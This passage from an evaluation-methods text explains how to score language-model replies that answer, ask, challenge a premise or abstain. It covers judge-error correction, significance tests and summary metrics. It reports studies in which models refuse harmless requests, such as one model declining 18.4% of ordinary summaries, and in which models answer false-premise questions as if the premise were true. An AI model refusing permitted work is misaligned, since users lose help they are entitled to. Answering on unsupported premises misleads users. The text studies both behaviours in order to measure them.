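| Says that no record exists of how often Holloway cleared his throat, then guesses 40 times | Answer | It gives the requested content without support |

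The rule for an answer followed by a question is the most debatable. Answer is the safer default, because a user who stops reading after "Scarlett Johansson" may leave with the wrong name, and a model that can take actions may book the wrong flight before it asks. Counting the reply as Ask is also reasonable, since the question gives the user a chance to correct the model. A separate count of such replies shows how much the results depend on this choice.

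As with gold actions, harmless slips don't count, so a reply that corrects the year of the first film and then names Holloway is an Answer, not a Challenge.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to problems with a missing premise into five categories. GPT-5, acting as the judge, assigns each reply to exactly one category.

| Category | What the reply does | Column in the action matrix |
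|---|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | Gives a definite answer based on invented information | Answer |
| Explicit assumption | Gives a definite answer and states the assumption behind it | Answer |
| Abstention | Recognises that information is missing and declines to give a definite answer | Abstain |
| Conditional formulation | Gives a formula with a variable for the missing information | Ask, under the rule for the dog's dose |
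| Active elicitation | Asks a clarifying question | Ask |

None of the categories corresponds to Challenge, so a test with false premises needs a category for it. Within the Answer column, it is still worth recording whether a reply states its assumptions or makes them silently, because a user can spot a stated assumption and correct it. Models seem to state their assumptions rarely. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, a phrase search found that only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions named an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

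The choice of categories can change which model looks better. Tong and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B to say "I don't know" to unanswerable problems and another to prefer asking, then answering conditionally, then abstaining. On a set of unanswerable maths problems, the first version scored higher, 95.2% to 91.3%, when only "I don't know" earned credit. The second scored higher, 51.5 to 45.7, on a scale from 0 to 100 based on the five categories. The second version had an advantage on that scale because its training rewarded the same categories in the same order.

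The two scores also used different prompts. For the first, Tong and colleagues added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A third version of the model, trained only on solvable problems, scored 74.1% with that instruction, but only 8.8 out of 100 on the score based on the five categories. A reply gets 50 points on that score for abstaining and more for asking or giving a formula, so at most about 18% of the model's replies can have done any of these. The model therefore abstains on about three quarters of unanswerable problems only with the added instruction.

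### Right, wrong and unreadable replies

The Answer column needs to be split into right and wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues' results show what the split adds.

| Version of the question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Asked or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.9% | 38.5% | 1.7% |
| Key detail missing | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% |

If every incomplete question belongs in the Ask row, the overcommitment rate is 66.3%, but nearly half of the answers counted as overcommitment were right. A right answer in this row may be a lucky guess, or the remaining words may have been enough to infer the answer, as Sadi and colleagues say happened for some items. When several models answer an item correctly without the missing detail, its gold label is worth rechecking.

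The evaluator must also decide what "right" means outside the Answer row. In the Ask row, it could mean that the answer fits the reading the user had in mind, or that it fits any reading. The two standards can give very different figures for the snake question, where "Scarlett Johansson" is always right by the looser one. In the Challenge and Abstain rows, any answer to the request as it stands is wrong or unsupported, so separating right answers from wrong ones adds no information.

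Some replies take no recognisable action. In the same study, four replies reached the 8,192-token limit without any text for the user, and Sadi and colleagues counted them as abstentions, as they had planned. The effect was small, but this rule makes a model look cautious if it often reaches the limit on hard problems. Such replies belong in a separate "unreadable" column, along with empty and garbled ones, but should stay in the row total because the user still didn't get the right action.

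If the connection to the server fails, the model may never have received the request, so the evaluator should send it again or, if that isn't possible, leave it out of every count. In a different part of their study, Sadi and colleagues first scored four failed calls as replies without a safety warning, then excluded them as missing data.

Unreadable replies can account for much of an apparent effect. Du and Hu altered models' internal states during writing to see whether the models would treat more requests as impossible. In one test with Mistral 7B, the effect fell from 34 percentage points to 4 when the researchers stopped counting degenerate text as a change in behaviour.

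### When readers share a mistake

Human raters can mislabel replies. The instructions in the study by Sadi and colleagues were to label each factual reply correct, incorrect or abstained, and to count replies that only asked for clarification as abstained. Two raters each labelled about half the replies, and both labelled a shared sample. They agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual replies in that sample, with a kappa of 0.853.

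A check of the labels against the instructions then found that the raters had marked many clarifying questions as incorrect answers, and a few as correct ones. In the shared sample, both raters had labelled all 19 of these questions incorrect, so the mistake raised their agreement. Sadi and colleagues changed 247 labels to "abstained", 238 of them for replies to incomplete questions.

The 251 abstentions in the final data are these 247 and the four replies that ran out of space. This implies that the raters had not labeled any factual reply "abstained". Without the correction, the models would have appeared never to ask, when they asked or declined on a third of incomplete questions. The error rate for answers to these questions would have been as high as 68%, instead of 52%.

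Counting how often raters used each label would have exposed the problem, because a label that nobody used in 1,420 replies is suspicious. Sadi and colleagues recommend checking the distribution of labels before analysis. It would also help to give raters a few test replies with known labels, including at least one bare question and several of the mixed cases above.

The audit covered only replies with clarifying or refusing language, so it would have missed a question in unusual wording. It also relied partly on an AI system for the review. Sadi and colleagues published every change with its original label, so others can check the decisions.

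### Correcting for a judge's errors

An evaluator can estimate how much a judge's errors distort the totals by having people check a sample of the judge's labels. Li, Zhou and colleagues had three people label 100 replies that their detector had already classified, and used the majority label as the standard. All three people agreed on 93 of the replies.

| Detector / people | Abstention | Answer |
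|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 30 | 13 |
| Answer | 3 | 54 |

The detector found 30 of the 33 abstentions (90.9% recall) and recognised 54 of the 67 answers (80.6% specificity). Most of the 13 answers it mistook for abstentions either expressed doubt but still gave an answer, or correctly answered "No" or "Neither". Some of these errors may reflect different instructions, because the human labellers had to label any reply with a concrete answer as answering, while the judge's prompt allowed such a reply to count as an abstention if it had caveats.

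Let $\pi$ be the true share of abstentions in a new set of replies, $s$ the detector's recall and $c$ its specificity. The detector flags a share $s$ of the abstentions and, by mistake, a share $1-c$ of the answers. The total share that it flags is therefore

$$q = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi),$$

which gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-(1-c)}{s+c-1}.$$

If the detector flags 30% of the new replies, the corrected rate is

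$$\frac{0.30-0.194}{0.909+0.806-1} \approx 0.15.$$

About half of the flags would be false alarms. Out of 1,000 replies, 148 would be abstentions, and the detector would flag about 135 of them. It would also flag about 165 of the 852 answers, for a total of about 300 flags.

This correction assumes that the majority view of the three people is right and that the detector is as accurate on the new replies as it was on the sample. A model that hedges more than the ones in the sample would probably cause more false alarms. If the detector flagged fewer than 19.4% of the new replies, the corrected rate would be negative, which could happen by chance or because the error rates don't apply to those replies.

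A sample of 100 replies also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If $m$ people-labelled abstentions and $k$ people-labelled answers went into the estimates of $s$ and $c$, and $N$ is the number of new replies, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}+\pi^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m}+(1-\pi)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{k}}.$$

With 33 hand-checked abstentions, 67 hand-checked answers and 1,000 new replies, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 27%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Hand-checking 400 answers instead of 67 would have cut the margin of error from about 12 points to 6.

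That interval doesn't account for how Li, Zhou and colleagues chose the sample. They selected replies partly by the detector's verdict and partly by the gold label, which fixed the mix of flagged and unflagged replies. Recall and specificity depend on that mix, so they may be different for replies in general. If 25% of all replies were flagged, instead of 43% as in the sample, and the flags were right as often as in the sample, recall would be about 82% and specificity 90%. The corrected rate would then be 28%.

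Another calculation starts from how often each verdict was right. People confirmed 30 of the 43 flags and found 3 abstentions among the 57 unflagged replies. Applied to the new set, these shares give

$$0.30\times\frac{30}{43}+0.70\times\frac{3}{57}\approx 0.25.$$

This approach suits new replies with the same mix of abstentions and answers as the checked replies. Recall and specificity are more suitable when the mix has changed but the detector still classifies each kind of reply as accurately as before. To estimate them properly, the evaluator should check a random sample or weight each checked reply by the number of replies it represents. The 15% figure therefore only illustrates the method and is not a reliable correction for this detector.

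### The correction for four actions

With four actions, the judge has its own confusion matrix. Let $J$ contain the share of replies of each true action that the judge assigns to each label, with true actions in rows. Let $T$ be the action matrix that accurate readers would produce and $O$ the one that the judge produces on average. Then

$$O = TJ, \qquad T = OJ^{-1}.$$

Suppose that people have checked a judge and found the following error rates, which are invented.

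| True action / judge's label | Answer | Ask | Challenge | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 95% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Ask | 5% | 70% | 0% | 25% |
| Challenge | 10% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Abstain | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Of the 100 replies in the Ask row, the judge labels 41 as answers, 42 as questions, none as challenges and 17 as abstentions. Only real questions get the label Ask, and the judge labels 70% of them correctly, so the row contains 42 / 0.70 = 60 questions. The judge labelled 3 of these as answers, so only 38 of the 41 replies in the Answer column are real answers. It labels 95% of real answers correctly, so the row contains 38 / 0.95 = 40 of them. It labelled the other 2 answers and 15 questions as abstentions, which accounts for all 17. The judge's table seems to show a model that abstains when it should ask, but the corrected row has 40 answers, 60 questions and no abstentions.

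With real data, chance can make some corrected counts negative. The evaluator should then fit the closest set of counts that has no negative values. If the judge can hardly tell questions from abstentions, two rows of $J$ become nearly the same, and small errors in the rates cause large errors in the corrected counts. In that case, improving the judge's instructions is better than correcting its output.

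The equation also requires the judge's errors to depend only on the action in the reply, not on the item's gold action. This may not hold if the judge is given the gold label, or if it recognises questions less reliably when the request has a false premise. The evaluator would then need a separate $J$ for each row of the action matrix, and therefore four times as many checked replies for the same precision.

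With about 100 checked replies for each true action, an error rate of 25% would have a margin of 8 or 9 percentage points. To include this uncertainty, the evaluator can repeatedly resample both the checked replies and the test items, recalculating the matrix each time. The correction adjusts only the totals, so a person still needs to read any reply used as an example or as training data.

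## Filling in the table and reading it

Each cell of the matrix is the number of items with a given gold action and predicted action. The two matrices below are for invented systems, A and B, tested on the same items, 100 for each gold action.

| System A: gold / predicted | Answer | Ask | Challenge | Abstain | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 96 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Ask | 45 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
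| Challenge | 40 | 4 | 52 | 4 | 100 |
| Abstain | 30 | 4 | 4 | 62 | 100 |
| Column total | 211 | 60 | 58 | 71 | 400 |

| System B: gold / predicted | Answer | Ask | Challenge | Abstain | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 62 | 8 | 2 | 28 | 100 |
| Ask | 6 | 54 | 4 | 36 | 100 |
| Challenge | 6 | 5 | 52 | 37 | 100 |
| Abstain | 4 | 2 | 2 | 92 | 100 |
| Column total | 78 | 69 | 60 | 193 | 400 |

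It helps to read every matrix in the same order: row counts, diagonal, largest off-diagonal cells, column totals, and then some of the replies.

The row totals show how many items each row is based on. Each row here has 100 items, so every count is also a percentage of its row. Row totals can also show whether a table's rows or columns are the gold actions. In Unlu's test of 32 items, the caption places the surplus answers under the ordinary prompt in the Answer row, while the text places them in the Answer column. Each gold action had eight items, so the gold actions must be whichever of the rows or columns always add up to eight.

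On the diagonal, A has a recall of 96% for Answer but only 50% for Ask and 52% for Challenge. B is strongest on Abstain, at 92%. Both diagonals add up to 260, so the two systems have the same accuracy.

The largest off-diagonal cells show each system's most common errors. A's are 45, 40 and 30, all in the Answer column. If a user doesn't say which *Jungle Book* film they mean, A is nearly as likely to name an actor as to ask. B's are 37, 36 and 28, all in the Abstain column. B tends to abstain even when it could have answered, asked a question or corrected a false belief.

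| Error | Items that allow it | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcommitment | 300 that don't call for an answer | 115 (38.3%) | 16 (5.3%) |
| Over-deferral | 100 that call for an answer | 4 (4.0%) | 38 (38.0%) |
| Wrong deferral | 300 that don't call for an answer | 21 (7.0%) | 86 (28.7%) |

B rightly withheld an answer on 284 items, but it chose the wrong alternative on 86 of them, so its low overcommitment rate is not enough to show good judgement.

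Comparing column totals with row totals shows which actions a model uses too often or too rarely. Answering was the right action for 100 items, but A answered 211 times and B answered 78 times. B abstained 193 times, almost twice as often as it should have.

The last step is to read replies from the worst cells, because a count can't show whether the system, the gold label or the judge was at fault. A's largest wrong cell holds 45 replies, few enough to read in full. Under one of Unlu's prompts, the model made only two errors, and both are debatable. In one, the user hadn't said what a piece of code should do with empty input, and the model chose a cautious default instead of asking. Unlu concedes that a reasonable engineer might do the same. In the other, the model corrected a false premise when the gold label was abstain, but the test had no category for challenges. An evaluator should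 also read some replies from the diagonal, where a mislabelled reply can look like a success.

### Shares of a row and shares of a column

Evaluators often normalise the matrix by converting its counts to percentages. Dividing each count by its row total shows how a system responds to each kind of request. For example, A answered 45% of the requests that lacked a detail. Dividing each count by its column total shows what share of each kind of reply went to each kind of request. Of A's 211 answers, 45 (21%) went to requests that lacked a detail. On the diagonal, row percentages are recall and column percentages are precision.

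Column shares change with the case mix, even if the system's behaviour doesn't. Suppose 700 of 1,000 real requests call for an answer and 100 call for each of the other actions. If A and B treat each kind of request as they did in the test, the expected counts in the Answer row are seven times as large and those in the other rows stay the same.

| Measure | Test with 100 items per row | 1,000 requests, 700 calling for an answer |
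|---|---|---|
| A's recall for Answer | 96% | 96% |
| A's precision for Answer | 45% | 85% |
| B's recall for Abstain | 92% | 92% |
| B's precision for Abstain | 48% | 25% |

An answer from A is much more likely to be appropriate under the new mix, and an abstention from B is much less likely to be. In general, let $w_i$ be the share of requests in use that call for action $i$, and $r_{ij}$ the share of row $i$ that falls in column $j$. Then

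$$\text{precision}_j = \frac{w_j\, r_{jj}}{\sum_i w_i\, r_{ij}}.$$

Reweighting is a standard correction for tables from samples that over-represent some categories. Pontius, in *Application to Categorical Error Assessment with Sampling*, says that an unbiased assessment requires converting such a table into an estimate for the whole population. A test with equal row totals is such a sample, so its column shares and column totals don't describe real use until someone reweights them.

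Row shares avoid this problem only if the requests in each row resemble those the model gets in use. If the ambiguity is always obvious in the test's requests but subtle in real ones, recall for Ask will also differ between the test and actual use.

### Three patterns of error

A and B each have one overfull column because the system takes a single action too often, whatever the request calls for. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a more extreme case from real data. The paper tests probes, which are classifiers that work from a language model's internal state, on statements labelled true, false or neither. For the model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and a set of statements about medical indications, one probe classified 91% of the "neither" statements correctly. But it also classified 84% of the true statements and 86% of the false ones as "neither", so the 91% alone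 overstates how well it can tell the categories apart.

Changing the prompt can move the surplus from one column to another. In Unlu's test, the Answer column held 18 of the 32 items under the ordinary prompt. Under the prompt that required a confidence rating, it held only the eight items that called for an answer. Unlu reports that the surplus moved to the Abstain column, which then held 18.

Sometimes the problem is confined to one row, because the system treats one kind of request as another. In a different result from *The Trilemma of Truth*, on statements about city locations, the classifier recognised 92% of true statements and 85% of false ones. But it labelled nearly all the "neither" statements false, which put almost the whole "neither" row in the "false" column.

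An overfull column suggests a general preference for an action, while a drained row suggests that the system doesn't recognise a kind of request or can't take the action it calls for. Unlu produced a drained row by removing the option to request support, along with the instruction to check for it, from a prompt. All eight items that called for that action moved to Abstain, and the overcommitment rate stayed the same. Before blaming a model for a drained row, an evaluator should check that the prompt allows the missing action.

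A system can also swap two actions, such as challenging users who left out a detail and asking questions of users who have a false belief. A complete swap seems unlikely in a working model and more probably means that two labels are mixed up in the scoring program. Partial swaps are more plausible, such as when a model responds to a false premise by asking what the user meant.

### Why matching totals prove little

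Suppose a system gets every Answer and Abstain item right but challenges all 100 Ask items and asks about all 100 Challenge items. Every column total is 100, as it would be for a perfect system, but recall is zero for both Ask and Challenge, and half the replies are wrong.

Geographers met the same problem when comparing maps. A simulated map can have the right amount of forest but put it in the wrong places, so Pontius (2000) distinguished errors of quantity from errors of location. Later methods divide the errors in a square table into three parts, which R Documentation's *diffMetrics* calls quantity, exchange and shift:

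- Quantity is the part due to wrong totals. It equals half the sum of the gaps between each column total and the corresponding row total.
- Exchange counts errors that cancel in pairs, such as one Ask item that gets a challenge and one Challenge item that gets a question.
- Shift is whatever remains. For example, a system might challenge on Ask items, abstain on Challenge items and ask on Abstain items, so that the totals match although no two actions have changed places.

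Of A's 140 errors, 111 are quantity errors, 26 are exchange errors and 3 are shift errors. B also makes 140 errors, of which 93 are quantity, 40 are exchange and 7 are shift. The system that swaps Ask and Challenge makes 200 errors, all of them exchange errors.

Totals can also match by accident, even for a system as one-sided as A. If the test had 2,900 Answer items and still 100 of each other kind, A at its present rates would answer 2,899 times, ask 116 times, challenge 86 times and abstain 99 times, all close to the correct totals. A would withhold an answer on 4% of the Answer items, or 116, which would offset the 115 answers it gave where it shouldn't, but its overcommitment rate would still be 38.3%.

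A system can therefore have matching totals and still make errors. A large mismatch does prove that there are errors, because the number of items in the wrong column must be at least the size of the mismatch.

### How much could be chance

The simple margin of error for a recall near 50% gives poor results near 0% or 100%, where many important cells lie. If a system makes an error on 1 of 100 items, the usual formula gives a range from −1% to 3%. The Wilson interval avoids negative rates. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent items, it runs between

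$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 1 of 100, it gives 0.2% to 5.4%.

Both A and B have a recall of 52 out of 100 for Challenge. The formula gives a centre of 51.9% and a margin of 9.6 points, so the interval is about 42% to 62%. This is too wide for us to tell whether either system challenges more than half of the false premises it meets. B's recall for Ask is 54% and A's is 50%, but this difference doesn't show that B is better at asking. A's recall for Answer is clearly higher than B's, since its interval of 90% to 98% lies far above B's 52% to 71%.

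Bowker's symmetry test asks whether errors run more in one direction than the other. Its null hypothesis is that each confusion is as common as its reverse, so that, for instance, the system answers when it should ask as often as it asks when it should answer. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the statistic as

$$Q = \sum_{i<j} \frac{(n_{ij} - n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij} + n_{ji}}.$$

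If the null hypothesis is true and the counts are large, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $R(R-1)/2$ degrees of freedom for $R$ categories. Four actions form six pairs, so there are 6 degrees of freedom, and $Q$ exceeds 12.6 by chance only about 5% of the time.

| Pair of actions | A's counts | A's contribution | B's counts | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and Ask | 2 and 45 | 39.3 | 8 and 6 | 0.3 |
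| Answer and Challenge | 1 and 40 | 37.1 | 2 and 6 | 2.0 |
| Answer and Abstain | 1 and 30 | 27.1 | 28 and 4 | 18.0 |
| Ask and Challenge | 1 and 4 | 1.8 | 4 and 5 | 0.1 |
| Ask and Abstain | 4 and 4 | 0.0 | 36 and 2 | 30.4 |
| Challenge and Abstain | 4 and 4 | 0.0 | 37 and 2 | 31.4 |
| Total | | about 105 | | about 82 |

Both totals are far larger than chance would produce. The contributions are more informative than the totals because they show that A's imbalance almost always involves Answer and B's almost always involves Abstain. A's higher total doesn't mean A is more biased. The statistic also grows with the size of the test, so doubling the number of items in every cell would double it.

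The test result also depends on the case mix. With 700 Answer items and the same rates of behaviour, A's statistic would fall from 105 to about 56, while B's would rise to about 290. With 2,900 Answer items, A's would be about 5, well within chance. The invented system that swaps all Ask and Challenge items scores zero, because each confusion is as common as its reverse. The test can show that errors are lopsided on a given set of items, but a low value is not evidence that a system behaves well.

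For small counts, SAS also offers an exact version of the test, which keeps the total for each pair fixed and calculates how often fair coin flips would split the errors at least as unevenly. If a pair has no errors, its fraction is 0/0 and contributes nothing, but the software still counts it toward the degrees of freedom unless the user asks for an adjustment. Neither version accounts for related items, such as four edits of the same request.

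### A model that errs in both directions

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device language model that Apple supplies to app developers. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, and 150 ordinary questions as controls. The model answered 69.1% of the false-premise questions as if the premise were true and refused only 0.7% of the controls, so on these items it looks like system A.

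The model behaved differently when asked to summarise harmless emails, news and other texts, refusing 57 of 310 requests, or 18.4%, while three other small models refused none. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Gold action and items | Answered | Withheld an answer | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: control questions | 149 | 1 | 150 |
| Answer: summaries | 253 | 57 | 310 |
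| Challenge: false premises | 76 | 34 | 110 |
| Column total | 478 | 92 | 570 |

If an evaluator combined all these items, the totals would nearly match, with 478 answers from the model and 460 items that called for one. Those totals would hide 134 errors, of which 76 were unwarranted answers and 58 were needless refusals. With only two columns, Bowker's test becomes McNemar's test, whose statistic here is $(76-58)^2/134 \approx 2.4$. That is below the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the test would show no clear imbalance between the two kinds of error.

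Combining the two kinds of Answer item would also give an over-deferral rate of 12.6%, which describes neither the questions nor the summaries. An evaluator needs to split a row when a system behaves this differently within it. The split also matters for finding a remedy. Pandey and colleagues argue that no single threshold explains the errors, because a more cautious model would refuse more summaries and a less cautious one would give more answers based on false premises. Apple's more permissive setting left refusals almost unchanged.

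The 69.1% is reasonably precise for 110 items. Pandey and colleagues give an interval of 60.0% to 77.3%, and the Wilson interval is almost the same. Their interval for the controls, 0.0% to 2.0%, is less convincing because it includes zero, and a model that refused one question can't have a true refusal rate of zero. The Wilson interval for the controls is 0.1% to 3.7%.

The audit's results can't fill a four-action matrix because its scoring program counts both declining to answer and challenging the premise as abstention. Recall for Challenge could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 30.9%. The program also relies on set phrases, so it might count a challenge in unusual words as an answer. The other small models answered 7.3% to 26.4% of the false-premise questions with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. All 76 of the unwarranted answers from Apple's model met that threshold, but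 the other models may have given more answers below it, so their overcommitment rates could be higher.

### Missing figures and invented ones

A Challenge row can also hide differences like this. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported claims to maths problems that lacked a necessary figure. One problem gave no price for the things Jones was selling. When the added claim was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total in dollars. When the added claim was that Jones sold each one for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

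Madiraju tested four models on 150 problems with each kind of claim. The results below are for claims about a person mentioned in the problem.

| Model | Said the question was unanswerable: irrelevant claim | Said the question was unanswerable: invented figure | Gave an answer: irrelevant claim | Gave an answer: invented figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
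| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

All four models objected less and answered more when they had a figure to calculate with. The same was true when the claim concerned someone the problem didn't mention.

These percentages aren't shares of a row in an action matrix, because a reply can object and then answer anyway. On the problems with an invented figure, Gemma-4-26B objected in 118 replies and answered in 73, so at least 41 of the 150 did both. Such replies belong in the Answer column if they leave the user with a definite figure. The answer rates are therefore the better guide to overcommitment, although they come from phrase matching. A check of 40 replies showed that the first scoring rule missed many answers, mostly on the problems with invented figures, so Madiraju rescored all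 the replies.

There is also a dispute about which row the problems belong in. With the irrelevant claim, the gold action is Ask if the user could supply the price, but with the invented figure, the user has apparently supplied it. As Madiraju acknowledges, a person who says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may want the model to assume that price. The gold action is then Answer, and Qwen2.5-7B's 40.0% is a low recall. If the labelling rule allows only facts from the original problem, the model should point out that the price has no support, and the same 40.0% is overcommitment. The prompts in the main experiment didn't tell the models which rule applied.

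Another of Madiraju's experiments avoids this difficulty. Gemma-4-E2B received partly worked solutions in which one intermediate value was either missing or wrong. The model could check a wrong value against the problem, so it had no reason to accept it. When the change came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 97.9% of the time if the value was missing but only 34.5% if it was wrong. It pointed out the wrong values only 34% of the time. This is better evidence that the model accepts false values it can use, though it comes from one small model.

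When asked about reading passages, Gemma-4-E2B objected to 94.7% of questions that asked for a missing fact but to only 52.7% of those that asserted it. The two Qwen models objected to at least 94% of each kind. Some replies went beyond accepting the user's assumption and included the false claim that the passage stated the invented fact.

A test of false premises should therefore include both premises that a model can calculate with and premises that it can't, and report recall separately for each. Otherwise, recall for Challenge will depend partly on how many of each kind the test contains.

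Madiraju also told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly labelled REJECT fell from 30.0% to 5.0%. Because the model got worse on both kinds of question, a change in caution alone can't explain the result. This was one prompt on one model, though, and such labels may still help in other cases, since listing the actions did reduce overcommitment in Unlu's test.

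## How accuracy and similar summaries hide one-sided errors

The invented system A's mistakes are mostly answering when it shouldn't, while B's are mostly abstaining when it shouldn't. Both take the right action on 260 of 400 items, so a reader who saw only their accuracy, 65%, couldn't tell that they differ.

### What accuracy adds up

As in the formula for precision, $w_i$ is the share of items that call for action $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the share of row $i$ in column $j$. Items that call for action $i$ and get it make up $w_i r_{ii}$ of the test, so

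$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_i w_i\, r_{ii}.$$

Accuracy is thus an average of the four recalls, weighted by the case mix. With 100 items in each row, every weight is a quarter:

$$\text{A: } \tfrac14(0.96+0.50+0.52+0.62)=0.65, \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac14(0.62+0.54+0.52+0.92)=0.65.$$

B is 34 points behind A on Answer, but 4 points ahead on Ask and 30 points ahead on Abstain, so the differences cancel.

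Accuracy depends only on the diagonal shares $r_{ii}$, so it doesn't reflect which wrong actions a model takes. Model A answered 45 of the requests that lacked a detail. If it had abstained on those 45, its overcommitment rate would have been 23.3% instead of 38.3%, but its accuracy would still have been 65%. On this test, a model with 65% accuracy could have an overcommitment rate anywhere from 0% to 46.7% and an over-deferral rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

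The same total can also be split by type of error. Let $a$ be the share of items that call for an answer, $D$ the over-deferral rate, $C$ the overcommitment rate and $W$ the wrong-deferral rate. Then

$$1-\text{accuracy} = aD + (1-a)(C+W).$$

| Type of error | Share of all items, A | Share of all items, B |
|---|---|---|
| Overcommitment | 28.75% | 4.0% |
| Over-deferral | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Wrong deferral | 5.25% | 21.5% |
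| Total | 35% | 35% |

Every error counts the same in this sum, whether the system gave the dog owner an invented dose or asked a needless question about a film. Weighted scores can count some errors more than others, but they still produce a single total.

### Other summaries of the same table

Evaluators often replace accuracy with another summary, usually because some classes are much larger than others. The table shows four common alternatives. It also includes another invented system, the "even system", which gets 65 items right in every row and spreads its errors so that every column totals 100.

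| Measure | A | B | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Macro F1 | 0.656 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.574 | 0.561 | 0.533 |

None of them separates A from B by more than 0.013, and two of them put the even system last.

Balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, is the plain average of the four recalls. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) describes it as a variant of accuracy meant to counteract the influence of class frequency. Here the classes are equal in size, so the two measures are the same. Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that any system that chooses its action without regard to the request scores $1/n$ on average with $n$ classes, which provides a useful baseline. For four actions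 the baseline is 25%, whether the system always answers or picks at random.

Cohen's kappa works here as it does for two labellers, with the gold and predicted actions in place of their labels. If $c_i$ is the share of all replies that fall in column $i$, chance agreement is

$$p_e = \sum_i w_i c_i.$$

With equal row totals, every $w_i$ is a quarter. The column shares always add up to 1, so $p_e$ is 25% however lopsided the columns are. Both systems then get

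$$\kappa = \frac{0.65-0.25}{1-0.25} = 0.533.$$

On a test with equal rows, kappa is just accuracy on a different scale.

Macro F1 does make some use of the column totals. The F1 of one action is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, which simplifies to

$$F1_i = \frac{2\,n_{ii}}{\text{row total}_i + \text{column total}_i},$$

and macro F1 is the average over actions. The separate F1 scores do point to the trouble. A's lowest is 0.617, for Answer, and B's lowest is 0.628, for Abstain. But A's precision is between 83% and 90% for the three actions it uses too rarely, and this makes up for its 45% precision on Answer. B gains in the same way from the actions it underuses, so the averages come out nearly equal.

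Even the F1 of a single action doesn't show the direction of the error. System A answered 96 times when it should have, answered 115 times when it should have taken another action, and missed 4 chances to answer. If the two error counts were swapped, its F1 would be the same, because for a given number of correct decisions to answer, F1 depends only on the total number of errors.

A second formula also goes by the name "macro F1". It takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which gives 0.703 for A and 0.688 for B. If one team scored A with this formula and another scored B with the usual one, A would seem to lead by 0.05. Opitz read 42 papers that describe shared tasks, in which teams compete on the same classification problem. Macro F1 was the most frequent measure, yet only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for the measure they used.

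The multiclass Matthews correlation is

$$\frac{p_o-p_e}{\sqrt{1-\sum_i c_i^2}\,\sqrt{1-\sum_i w_i^2}},$$

where $p_o$ is accuracy. The numerator is 0.40 for all three systems. The sum of the $c_i^2$ grows as a system concentrates its replies on one action: it is 0.250 for the even system, 0.323 for B and 0.353 for A. A larger sum makes the denominator smaller and the score higher, so A's habit of answering everything actually helps it. Opitz notes that this measure favours classifiers with uneven predictions. A system with A's column totals and an accuracy of only 63% would still score 0.546, ahead of the even system.

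Opitz also describes a geometric version of balanced accuracy, which multiplies the four recalls and takes the fourth root. It penalises a very low recall more than the plain average does, so the even system scores highest, at 0.650. But A and B score almost the same, at 0.627 and 0.633. The measure can show that a system is uneven, but not which action it overuses.

Opitz re-examined a 2017 contest in which systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% for the three classes, while the fifth-placed system had 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. Their accuracies were close, at 65.8% and 66.4%. The organisers ranked by balanced accuracy, which put the system with more uneven recalls ahead by 68.1% to 66.9%.

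### How the case mix picks the winner

The tie between A and B depends on the rows having equal totals. Suppose 80% of requests call for an answer, 10% for a question, 5% for a challenge and 5% for an abstention, and each system handles each kind as it did in the test.

| Measure | A | B | Always answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% | 25% |
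| Cohen's kappa | 0.597 | 0.329 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.693 | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.605 | 0.401 | undefined |

A now looks like a good system and B looks worse than one that answers every request, though neither has changed. Out of 1,000 such requests, 200 don't call for an answer. A answers 80 of those, so its overcommitment rate is 40% despite its 87.5% accuracy. B answers only 11 of the 200, but it withholds an answer on 304 of the 800 requests that call for one.

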